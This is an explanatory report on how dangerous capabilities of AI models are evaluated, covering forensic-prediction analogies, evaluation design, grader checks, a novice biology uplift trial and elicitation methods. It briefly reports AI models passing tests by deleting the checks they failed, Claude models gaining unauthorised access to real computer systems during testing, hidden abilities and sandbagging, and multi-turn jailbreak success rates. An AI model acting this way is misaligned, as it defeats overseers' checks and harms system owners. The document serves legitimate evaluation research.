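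Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The gap was as large as 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists usually count as a large effect. Everyone scored the same cases, so differences between offenders can't explain the gap. The experts may not have known that they were favouring one side.

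Researchers may have a similar attachment to tools they designed. Singh and colleagues (2013) found that studies that a tool's designer helped write reported predictive validity about twice as high as independent studies. None of the 25 studies by designers disclosed a conflict of interest. Designers may know best how to use their own tools, which could account for some of the gap, but independent results are still a better guide to how a tool will perform for other people.

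### An examination without warning

Ernest Smith faced a murder charge in Texas after his accomplice shot a shop clerk during a robbery. The judge ordered a psychiatric examination to find out whether Smith was competent to stand trial. James Grigson, a psychiatrist, interviewed him in jail for about 90 minutes and concluded that he was.

A jury convicted Smith and then had to decide, among other things, whether he would probably commit further violence. The prosecutors' only witness at the sentencing hearing was Grigson, who was not on their witness list. Relying on the same interview, he told the jury that Smith was a severe sociopath whose condition would only get worse. He based this largely on Smith's account of the robbery, and especially on Smith's failure to express remorse. The jury's answers made a death sentence mandatory.

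Nobody had told Smith that he could remain silent or that prosecutors could use his answers to seek his execution. His lawyers had not been told in advance that the examination would cover his future dangerousness. In *Estelle v. Smith* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that using the examination in this way violated his right not to incriminate himself and his right to a lawyer's help. The ruling invalidated his death sentence but not his conviction.

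The Court still allowed predictions of dangerousness. A defendant could agree to be examined for that purpose, and prosecutors could prove dangerousness by other means. If Smith had been warned and had refused to answer, Grigson could still have examined his competence, as long as the results were used only to judge competence. This limit makes sense for measurement as well as law, because an interview good enough to judge whether someone understands a trial may be a poor basis for predicting what he will do years later.

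### A prediction without an examination

In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court considered predictions about a man the experts had never met. A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. At his sentencing hearing, Grigson and another psychiatrist, John Holbrook, answered long hypothetical questions that described Barefoot's record and the crime. Barefoot had four earlier non-violent convictions, two for drug offences and two for illegally possessing firearms. Holbrook said that Barefoot would probably commit further violence. Grigson put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute". After an hour, the jury gave the answers that required a death sentence.

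The American Psychiatric Association supported Barefoot's appeal and told the Court that psychiatrists' predictions of long-term violence were wrong about two times out of three. The Court still upheld the sentence. The majority reasoned that if ordinary jurors could judge future dangerousness, it made little sense to bar psychiatrists from giving an opinion. It also noted that courts rely on similar predictions when they decide on bail, parole and psychiatric detention. It trusted the defence to expose weak testimony through cross-examination and its own experts, although Barefoot's lawyers had called no expert at his trial.

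Justice Harry Blackmun disagreed, arguing that psychiatrists had no special skill in predicting long-term violence and tended to predict too much of it. He also doubted that a trial would correct the problem, because jurors may accept a claim uncritically if it looks scientific. In *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, Perlin and colleagues (2024) call the ruling the most widely criticised criminal procedure decision of modern times.

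The association's figure does not by itself show that psychiatrists were guessing, because in the 5% example above, about two in three alarms were false even though the test was good. Mossman reanalysed earlier studies in 1994 and found that clinicians could tell violent from non-violent patients modestly better than chance. But Grigson still had no grounds for claiming complete certainty, because predictions of violence are often wrong, whether because the psychiatrist lacks skill or because violence is rare.

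Experts continued to make unstructured predictions after the ruling. In *Coble v. Texas* (2011), a psychiatrist who had not met the defendant for 18 years judged him dangerous without using a structured tool. The American Psychological Association objected that structured tools offered a "modest advantage" over such judgements. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, leaving the death sentence in place.

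### What carries over to AI models

The comparison with AI is imperfect, partly because predicting violence is more like judging a model's propensity, or the overall risk from releasing it, than testing its capability.

Inconsistency between judges is a problem in both fields. Anthropic's 0-to-4 scale for its biology specialists is a little like structured professional judgement, since it fixes the meaning of each rating but leaves the choice of rating to the expert. *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement* extends the approach to a non-human subject, proposing it for assessing the risk that a dog will bite.

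An automated test suite is more like actuarial scoring, because a fixed rule produces the result. But an actuarial tool comes with a record of how often people with each score reoffended. Nobody knows how often models with a given test score contribute to serious harm. Evaluators would struggle to compile such a record, because a developer who restricts a model after a worrying result won't find out what attackers would have done with it. Psychologists have a similar problem with people the courts detain, but they can follow those who go free.

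Allegiance is a plausible concern too, since developers often grade their own models. The experiment by Murrie and colleagues did not involve people who evaluate AI models, so it can't show whether they lean towards their employer or by how much. But it is a reason not to assume that professional training and a scoring guide will prevent that bias.

Base rates affect any imperfect test, including tests of AI models. If few models have a particular dangerous capability, a test with even a modest false-positive rate may produce mostly false alarms. But evaluators don't know the base rate, and it can change quickly. For example, no model could solve the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking challenges until about a year before Claude Mythos Preview solved most of them. Evaluators who assume a capability is as rare as it was in the last generation of models could dismiss a correct warning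 about the next.

AI evaluators have one advantage over psychologists because they can copy a model and run the same test on it many times. A person remembers the first interview and may change before the second.

But models don't stay in use long enough for the follow-up that forensic psychology depends on. In the review by Fazel and colleagues, researchers followed people for an average of just over four years, whereas Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 about four months apart. Even if researchers could record all the harm that one of these models contributed to over four years, newer models would have replaced it long before the study ended, and the results might not apply to the newer ones.

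## How is a structured evaluation built?

To build a structured evaluation, evaluators start with a possible harm and identify the ability that would enable it. They then choose tasks to test that ability, a scoring rule, and a result that would count as a warning. They settle all of this before they see how the model performs. The early steps matter most, because careful scoring can't make up for testing the wrong ability.

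### What the official guidance covers

No single official document covers the whole process. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026, is a step-by-step guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It is meant for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, and it does not cover how to build a new test or interpret the results. It also excludes red-teaming, uplift trials, propensity tests, expert assessments, open-world evaluations and tests of AI agents, although many of its practices apply to agents too. The AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, for example, is outside its scope.

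In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. When it announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST accepted that benchmarks cannot meet every objective and said it expected to write guidelines for other kinds of test. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that the draft recommends benchmarks mainly for tasks that are structured, stable and easy to verify. They work less well when the task is subjective or involves people. In August 2026, NIST released another draft, on how organisations can build their own evaluations (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026).

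The European Union sets standards that a test should meet. Its guidance is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3 of that chapter requires three things of a model evaluation:

- **Internal validity.** The result reflects what the evaluators meant to test, and not a fault in the test.
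- **External validity.** The result also holds outside the test, in real conditions.
- **Reproducibility.** Another team that repeats the work gets the same result.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the appendix also asks developers to match their elicitation to the abilities of people who might misuse the model. The code is voluntary, so it does not apply to developers that do not sign it. Evaluators still need a procedure for reaching the appendix's goals. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may help, for both benchmarks and uplift trials.

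### From a threat to a set of tasks

A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. Without one, evaluators may test an ability that no realistic attacker needs, or give the model far less time and money than an attacker would. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, compared how twelve developers describe attackers in their safety policies. The developer Magic specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker for either cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

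Zhang proposes that evaluators describe an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time before they test. These details affect the design of the test. For example, an evaluator choosing between giving a model five attempts and a hundred needs to know how many the attacker could make.

The threat model also determines what kind of assessment the evaluators run. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds. In a relative assessment, evaluators check whether a new model is weaker than one that a developer has already judged safe enough. In a bottleneck assessment, they check whether the model removes an obstacle that experts think prevents severe harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. In a threat simulation, people or models work through a large part of the harmful activity in a safe form. A bottleneck assessment is misleading if the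 experts chose the wrong obstacle. A threat simulation doesn't depend on that choice, but it takes more work.

Evaluators then define the exact capability they want to measure, which the Network calls the measurement construct. "Cyber skill" is too vague because two evaluators could test different things under that name. "Taking over a small, weakly defended company network without human help" is much more precise. A precise definition also limits what evaluators can claim afterwards. If the capability has several parts, they should measure each separately, so that strength in one doesn't hide weakness in another.

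A test has construct validity if it measures the capability that the evaluators defined. Biology benchmarks can lack it. Many use questions that experts wrote in technical language, yet people often treat a high score as a sign that the model would help a novice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that an expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a novice may be able to do neither. A score that is good evidence of what a model knows can therefore be poor evidence of how much it would help a novice.

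Evaluators need tasks that range in difficulty. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the strongest models from one another, as happened when Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge. If the tasks are so hard that every model scores zero, evaluators can't tell which models are close to succeeding. The tasks should also vary in form, since a model might otherwise fail all of them because of one quirk they share.

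Another problem is contamination, where a model has seen the test questions in training and so scores higher than it would on new ones. Evaluators can reduce it by keeping questions or answers private. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST started a testing programme in July 2026 that hides the test data from developers, although it will initially cover models that work with images as well as text.

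A score also needs a baseline, because 10% could be impressive on one test and poor on another. The choice of baseline affects the conclusion. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b for anyone to download, it tested the model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Zhang reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's own leading closed model, and that the best models on the test came within five points of the estimated score for human experts. The first comparison suggests that the release would add little for someone who already had access to the closed model, while the second suggests how much it might add for someone who had access to neither that model nor experts.

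### From a protocol to a report

The protocol is the full procedure for running the test, including the prompts, tools, settings and number of attempts. Writing it down prevents evaluators from treating two models differently without noticing. But identical treatment isn't always fair, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. The Network therefore recommends always scoring models the same way, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance.

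Evaluators usually adjust prompts and settings as they go, which can inflate the score if they do so on the same questions they report. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests splitting the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploring, 70% to 80% of the whole for refining methods, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final result only. Keeping the final set unseen matters more than the exact shares.

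The scoring rule specifies what counts as success and how to combine several attempts at one task. Counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds is appropriate when the attacker can keep trying. If the first failure would alert the victim, evaluators should use the average success rate instead. Evaluators who choose the rule after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the answer they prefer.

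Evaluators could also move the line between a safe result and a worrying one, so they should state in advance which result would cross the threshold. Anthropic did so for its virus-protocol trial but not for its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6. Preregistration makes such a commitment easier to check. As the Network describes it, evaluators document, review and approve the planned experiments and a draft report before setting up the model for testing.

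None of this determines what threshold evaluators should use. The Network leaves interpretation out of its guide, and Hong and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how much help to a novice is meaningful. Preregistering a threshold prevents evaluators from changing it unnoticed, but it may still be too high or too low.

Once the test is running, evaluators debug it by reading transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. A model may fail because it misread an instruction, put its answer in the wrong format or refused without saying so, and any of these can hide a real capability. It may also succeed by finding the solution in a leftover file or deleting the check it was failing. Scores can also be low because the company hosting the model runs a compressed version that performs worse. Evaluators can often catch this by comparing early results with the developer's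 published scores.

Debugging can also introduce bias. If evaluators read only the transcripts of failed attempts, they can find successes wrongly marked as failures but not the opposite error, so their corrections can only raise the score. Anthropic's follow-up to its staff survey had the same weakness in reverse. Evaluators can avoid this by deciding beforehand to read a random sample of both successes and failures.

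The evaluation report should give the model's exact version, the settings, the scoring method and the uncertainty in the result. Without these details, nobody can repeat the test or tell whether a later difference comes from the model or the method. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends giving readers enough information to understand a result, trust it and use it responsibly. The report should also limit its claims to what the test covered. But evaluators of dangerous capabilities can't always publish everything. Zhang notes that secrecy may keep hazardous information from spreading but also make the work harder for others to check.

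### When a program marks the answers

Automated grading is easy when a task has one checkable result, such as a hidden flag, but harder when a correct answer can be worded in many ways. A simple program may reject a correct answer because its wording is unfamiliar, so evaluators often have another language model grade answers using a rubric. That model can also make mistakes, and may give the same answer different marks on different occasions.

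To check a grader, evaluators have people mark a representative sample of the answers it graded and compare the two sets of marks. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, but this can be misleading when successes are rare. Suppose people pass 20 of 200 answers. A grader that failed every answer would agree with them 90% of the time but miss all 20 successes.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this by subtracting the agreement that one would expect by chance. Suppose a better grader passes 14 of the 20 good answers and 10 of the 180 bad ones. It agrees with people on 184 of the 200 answers, or 92%. People pass 10% of the answers and the grader passes 12%, so by chance they would agree on 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.88, or 80.4%. Kappa is then:

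(0.92 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = about 0.59.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the grader that fails everything. It combines both kinds of error in one number, so evaluators should also report each kind separately. The grader in this example misses 30% of the real successes, a serious fault in a test for dangerous capabilities, although its overall pass rate is only two percentage points too high.

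Evaluators can use the human marks to correct the grader's result with a method called prediction-powered inference. They take the grader's average over all the answers and adjust it by the average difference between the human marks and the grader's marks in the sample that people checked. For example, if the grader passes 12% of 10,000 answers, and in the sample its pass rate is two percentage points higher than the human pass rate, the corrected estimate is 10%. Errors in the human marks can make the correction wrong, and the correction is uncertain when people have checked few answers.

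Sometimes the answer key is wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes such errors in τ-bench, a benchmark that tests AI agents on customer service, and how they affected a test of whether agents could predict their own success. If the key wrongly marked a solved task as a failure, an agent that was confident in its solution looked overconfident. On tasks with verified answers, almost every agent's predictions looked better. The comment concludes that grading errors may distort measurements of how well agents predict their own success more than they distort measurements of accuracy.

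Similarly, Anthropic found grading errors in Cybench. Someone has to check the answer key itself for such errors, because people using a faulty key will make the same mistakes as an automated grader, so comparing the two might not reveal them.

### What each method can establish

Automated tests, structured expert red-teaming and uplift trials provide different kinds of evidence. In structured red-teaming, experts work through agreed scenarios and rate the model on a rubric, as Anthropic's biology specialists did.

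| Method | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated test | Whether a model can do defined tasks, and how it compares with other models | Whether a person could put its answers to use |
| Structured expert red-teaming | Whether a knowledgeable person can get useful help from the model in a long, open-ended exchange | How much more people would achieve with the model than without it |
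| Uplift trial | How much the model changes what a particular group achieves in a set time | What more skilled people, a later model or a longer effort would achieve |

Automated tests can cover a lot of material cheaply. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions that PhD-level virologists wrote about laboratory problems. But real users ask follow-up questions, misunderstand answers and try again, and a fixed set of questions captures little of that.

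Experts can follow up on vague answers and judge whether an idea is good. Their results depend heavily on who takes part and what resources they have, so evaluators should be cautious about comparing panels. The panels also have no control group, so even if experts find a model useful, they can't know how well they would have done without it.

An uplift trial has a comparison group, but its result still depends on the task. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices answered biosecurity questions, some with several frontier models and others with only an internet search. Those with models were about four times as accurate. Two of those models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were also available to the novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, but the result there was very different.

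### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial to find out whether language models' strong scores on biology benchmarks would translate into practical help for beginners. People with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together stood in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave each participant a goal but no instructions.

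The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use both the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 participants had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Before the assignment, everyone had the same four hours of training in using language models, so the groups differed in access rather than training.

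The researchers registered their plan before the participants started. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks. They registered the detailed statistical plan later, but before they knew which participants had used models. Participants submitted their samples under code names, and staff assessed samples from both groups in mixed batches. Only two coordinators, who took no part in the scoring or analysis, knew who was in which group. The participants knew whether they had a model, which may have affected their effort or confidence.

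The researchers changed some criteria during and after the trial. On the second day, after few people had met the standard for the opening task, they added a lower one that let participants move on. After the trial, they cut the result required for one core task to a fifth of its original level because of limits in the experimental set-up. They did this before they knew which participants had used models, so they could not have chosen the change to favour one group, but it made success easier than originally planned.

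Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models making completion much less likely or more than twice as likely. If two more people in the model group had finished, the group's rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the rate with only the internet.

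The tasks were much harder than expected, which was the main problem. When they planned the trial, the researchers assumed completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It could easily have missed an effect that would matter to a government.

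The individual tasks gave some signs that models helped. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But this comparison is weaker evidence, because people chose how often to attend after they were randomly assigned, and having access to a model may have affected that choice.

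The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and in people's skill. They estimated that access to language models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% chance that access helps at all. They did the pooling after low completion rates had weakened their planned analysis, so the estimate deserves less weight than a preregistered result would.

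They also divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that more people with models reached 21 of them, which the final outcome alone would not have shown. A model may therefore help beginners get started and progress further even if they still don't finish in eight weeks.

The trial provides reasonable evidence that access to mid-2025 models did not let most novices complete this work in eight weeks. If the assumptions behind the pooled estimate hold, a very large average effect is also unlikely. The models may still have helped. Five people completed the work using only the internet, so the trial does not show that it is beyond a novice without AI.

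The trial is even weaker evidence about other attackers and later models. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so the trial could overstate what a novice could do. But it may also understate how much models can help. Two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only during the last few weeks, and participants had no specialised biology software built on top of the models. Some participants may also have missed much of what the models could do. For example, 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

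### Does structure favour what is easy to score?

One objection to structured evaluation is that it draws evaluators towards abilities that are easy to score. The Network acknowledges this about automated tests, and warns that evaluators may measure a convenient substitute for the ability they care about. It is easier for a program to check whether a model found a software flaw than whether it would adapt when a real attack went wrong. If evaluators test only what a program can check, they may report that a model is safe because they never examined the ability that makes it dangerous.

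The researchers at Princeton University make a related criticism of the NIST draft. They argue that benchmarks concentrate on accuracy and treat all failures alike. An agent that returns an answer in the wrong format can get the same score as one that deletes a company's database. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a failed attack that nobody notices differs greatly from one that alerts the victim, because an undetected attacker can try again.

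Defenders of structure can reply that a structured test need not be automated. Hong and colleagues fixed their tasks and main outcome in advance, but they tested how beginners worked in a laboratory, which is hard to automate. They also recorded partial progress, which told them more than success or failure alone. The Network recommends that evaluators decide explicitly whether automation suits the ability being tested. It also recommends that they often use automated tests for screening, with people periodically reviewing the results.

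These replies show that evaluators can avoid the problem, but not that they usually will. Uplift trials take much longer than automated tests, so a developer with a release date to meet has a reason to rely on the automated ones.

Even a well-funded structured evaluation can miss a danger that nobody thought to test for. A sample safety framework from METR (2025), based partly on the EU code, therefore combines the code's three scientific standards with open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Evaluators who find a surprising ability in open-ended testing can then write a structured test to measure it.

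## How hard must evaluators push the model?

Evaluators need to push a model at least as hard as the attackers they worry about would. If they try less hard, a low score may reflect their lack of effort instead of a limit in the model. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance evaluators got from a model and what they would have got with better elicitation. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because nobody knows the best a model can do. But researchers can measure part of it by improving one condition and testing again, or by hiding an ability in a model and checking whether an elicitation method finds it.

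### What a low score can hide

A capable model can fail because it refuses or misreads an instruction, or because it runs out of computing budget halfway through. It may also have no tool for running code, so it can't check whether its attack program works.

Sometimes a model fails a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, to test attacks on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but got stuck on sections made up of ordinary IT systems, so the institute did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking operational technology. Help Net Security reported that Mythos Preview completed both of the institute's networks in later testing.

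These problems nearly always lower the score, and more runs don't correct that bias. More runs with GPT-4 Turbo's weaker scaffold, for example, would only have estimated its misleading 5% success rate on buffer overflows more precisely.

### Which attacker does each setting represent?

Some attackers could use every method of elicitation and others almost none, so the right setting for a test depends on the threat model.

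| Setting | What it adds | Attacker it represents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released model, single prompts | Nothing | A casual user with no special skill |
| Released model, long conversations | Persistence | A patient person with an ordinary account |
| Reduced-refusal version | Answers that the released model would withhold | Someone who gets past the safeguards |
| Better scaffold | Tools, memory and repeated steps | A group with good programmers |
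| More computing per attempt | Room to recover from mistakes and finish long tasks | A well-funded group |
| Further training | Practice on similar tasks | Someone who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves |

OpenAI adopted this kind of matching in the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks. It said it would test a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using the most capable settings and the best scaffolds available. The aim was to approximate the most that attackers were likely to get from the model. If OpenAI planned to publish a model's weights, it would also consider what attackers could achieve by training the model further.

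Evaluators who have a reduced-refusal version of the model don't need to defeat its safeguards themselves. If they tried and failed, they wouldn't know whether the safeguards were strong or a more skilled attacker could get past them.

But such a version is also more dangerous to test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the AI Security Institute's own August incident, was also running without these safeguards. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic has temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access. This is safer, but an attacker's model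 would have internet access, so results from a sealed environment may understate what it could do.

### One prompt or a whole conversation?

To find out how well the released model's safeguards hold, evaluators have to test that model rather than a reduced-refusal version. The result depends heavily on how long they keep trying to get past the safeguards.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) gives recommendations based on the company's experience. It defines a safety evaluation as a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of its specific capabilities. One of its main concerns is that a model may handle a user's first message well but respond badly a few messages later. A series of questions can also reveal a harmful purpose that no single question shows.

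Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the kind of test Anthropic recommends. One AI model plays the user and reacts to each answer from the model under test, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives any inappropriate response. Anthropic also wants evaluators to count unnecessary refusals, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for a simple single-prompt test and at least 100 for a complex conversational one.

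Counting a whole conversation as a failure because of one bad reply makes sense if that reply alone could do the damage. But it also makes scores depend on conversation length. Suppose each reply has a 2% chance of being bad, independently of earlier replies. The model would fail 2% of single-prompt tests, 18% of conversations with ten replies (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 64% of those with fifty. Evaluators therefore shouldn't directly compare failure rates from conversations of different lengths.

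Cisco, a company that sells network and security products, measured the difference on 15 closed models, meaning models whose weights the developers had not published. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco used 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations, which averaged just under five prompts each. These are some of the success rates for the attacks:

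| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon's Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The ranking of the models changed as well as the rates. Gemini 3 Pro looked much safer than Nova Micro on single prompts but did far worse in conversations. A setting could also matter as much as the choice of model. When Cisco turned on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of conversational attacks fell from 88.3% to 43.5%.

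Nova Micro was one of three Amazon models that resisted attacks better in conversations than on single prompts. This is odd, because an attacker in a conversation can send the same first message and then keep going. The result suggests that Cisco's two sets of attacks were not equally difficult, so some of the rise for the other models may come from the choice of attacks. Cisco also has a commercial interest in showing that models need outside protection. Even so, the ninefold rise for GPT-5.4 is hard to dismiss and is a good reason not to rely on single prompts alone.

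Five prompts may still be too few. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) notes that conversational benchmarks usually run for three to ten turns, while some reported cases of harm involving chatbots developed over weeks or months. The study tested open models, whose weights anyone can download, in much longer conversations. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, similar to results on single-prompt benchmarks, but these rates did not reliably predict how the models behaved later.

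Simulated users introduce an error of their own. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), a study of how models respond to people with eating disorders, tested them in a pilot. They steered the conversations away from the original question, so the effect being studied couldn't be separated from the change of subject. The study used single prompts instead, and acknowledges that this might make the models look safer than they are.

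### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

By 2023, researchers had shown that cheap improvements made after training could greatly change what a model can do. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues surveyed methods such as better prompts, tools and scaffolds. For each method, they estimated how much more computing power in training would have produced the same gain on a benchmark. Most methods matched the gain from more than a fivefold increase, and some matched more than a twentyfold one. When a method involved further training, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

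An attacker who could not afford to train a frontier model might therefore still be able to improve one considerably. The survey covered older models and ordinary benchmarks, so its figures are not estimates for today's models on dangerous tasks.

A survey of this kind shows that elicitation helps, but not how much ability remains undiscovered. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) studied this by training models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Because the researchers knew what each model could do with the password, they could check how much of that ability an elicitation method recovered without it.

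Training a locked model on a few high-quality examples of the task often fully recovered the ability. It could also recover other hidden abilities, including some locked with different passwords. When the researchers had no examples and could only reward good answers, training still often worked but was less reliable. This lower reliability is a problem when testing for abilities beyond those of human experts, since there may be nobody who can write good examples.

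*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, made the test harder by hiding abilities with circuit breaking, a technique that resists elicitation better than an ordinary password lock. The researchers compared better prompts, further training, and steering, which means altering a model's internal activity while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompts recovered the hidden ability but steering did not. On a coding task, only further training recovered it from the circuit-broken models. The researchers therefore recommend further training whenever evaluators can do it.

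An evaluator who had tried only prompts on the coding task would have wrongly reported that the model lacked the ability. But these experiments can't show how well the same methods work on abilities that nobody deliberately hid, or on a model that chooses to underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

### More computing for each attempt

The AI Security Institute uses a simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, to test whether a model can sustain a long attack. The attack has 32 steps across many machines and several separate parts of the network. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so a model has to keep track of what it has found and recover from its mistakes. The institute counts the steps completed as well as full takeovers, and plots them against the number of tokens the model has used.

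The models kept making progress as their budgets rose towards the limit of 100 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that none of the tested models completed the network with fewer than 30 million tokens. If the institute had stopped every attempt at 10 million, it would have recorded no full takeovers.

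The institute first reported this effect on shorter hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an experiment with the AI security company Irregular on models released in or before November 2025. The models had an unusually large budget of up to 50 million tokens per attempt and a tool that condensed their earlier work so that they could keep track of a long session. About 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra budget than older ones, many of which soon stopped making progress.

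In 2026, the institute extended the work to seven benchmarks. The Decoder gives these results:

| What the institute measured | Change in token budget | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on software engineering tasks | 1 million to 10 million | Rose by about 25% |
| Success on difficult academic questions | Up to 5 million | Rose by about 22% |
| Success on medical questions | Above the standard budget | No further gain |
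| Time horizon of one current model | 2.5 million to 50 million | Rose from about 40 minutes to four hours |
| Time horizon across the leading models | 2.5 million to 50 million | Rose from about two hours to 14 hours |

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to the institute, extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. That would explain why extra computing didn't improve performance on the medical questions.

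A fixed token budget also restricts models most on long tasks. The institute compared human working time with token use on 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. A task that takes a person a minute requires thousands of tokens from a model, an hour-long task requires millions, and a week-long task requires billions. Token use rises faster than human working time, so a limit that is more than sufficient for an hour-long task can make a week-long one impossible.

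The token budget can affect how fast AI seems to be improving. With 50 million tokens, time horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days, compared with every 67 to 91 days at the lower budget. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

A low, fixed token limit can still be useful for tracking a trend. AISI uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which it calls relatively low, so that it can measure time horizons and compare models. Without any limit, models would solve so many of the existing tasks that AISI could no longer calculate a reliable time horizon. But results under a low limit are a poor basis for judging what a well-funded attacker could do.

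A single attempt with a large token budget is affordable. The institute's attempts with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive when evaluators repeat such attempts across many tasks. An attacker may have only one target and can spend the entire budget on it, while an evaluator has to spread the same money over a test suite.

Success on the institute's tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The institute gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or between four and five doublings, each adding about 5.4 percentage points. On the same trend, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. The trend must level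 off because no success rate can exceed 100%, but evaluators can't tell where it will do so by testing at a single budget.

### Results that are too high

Evaluators can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in an attacker's hands. They may spend months building a scaffold that no realistic attacker could build, or give the model a hint that an attacker wouldn't know to give. The result then shows what the model can do with help that the attacker in the threat model wouldn't have.

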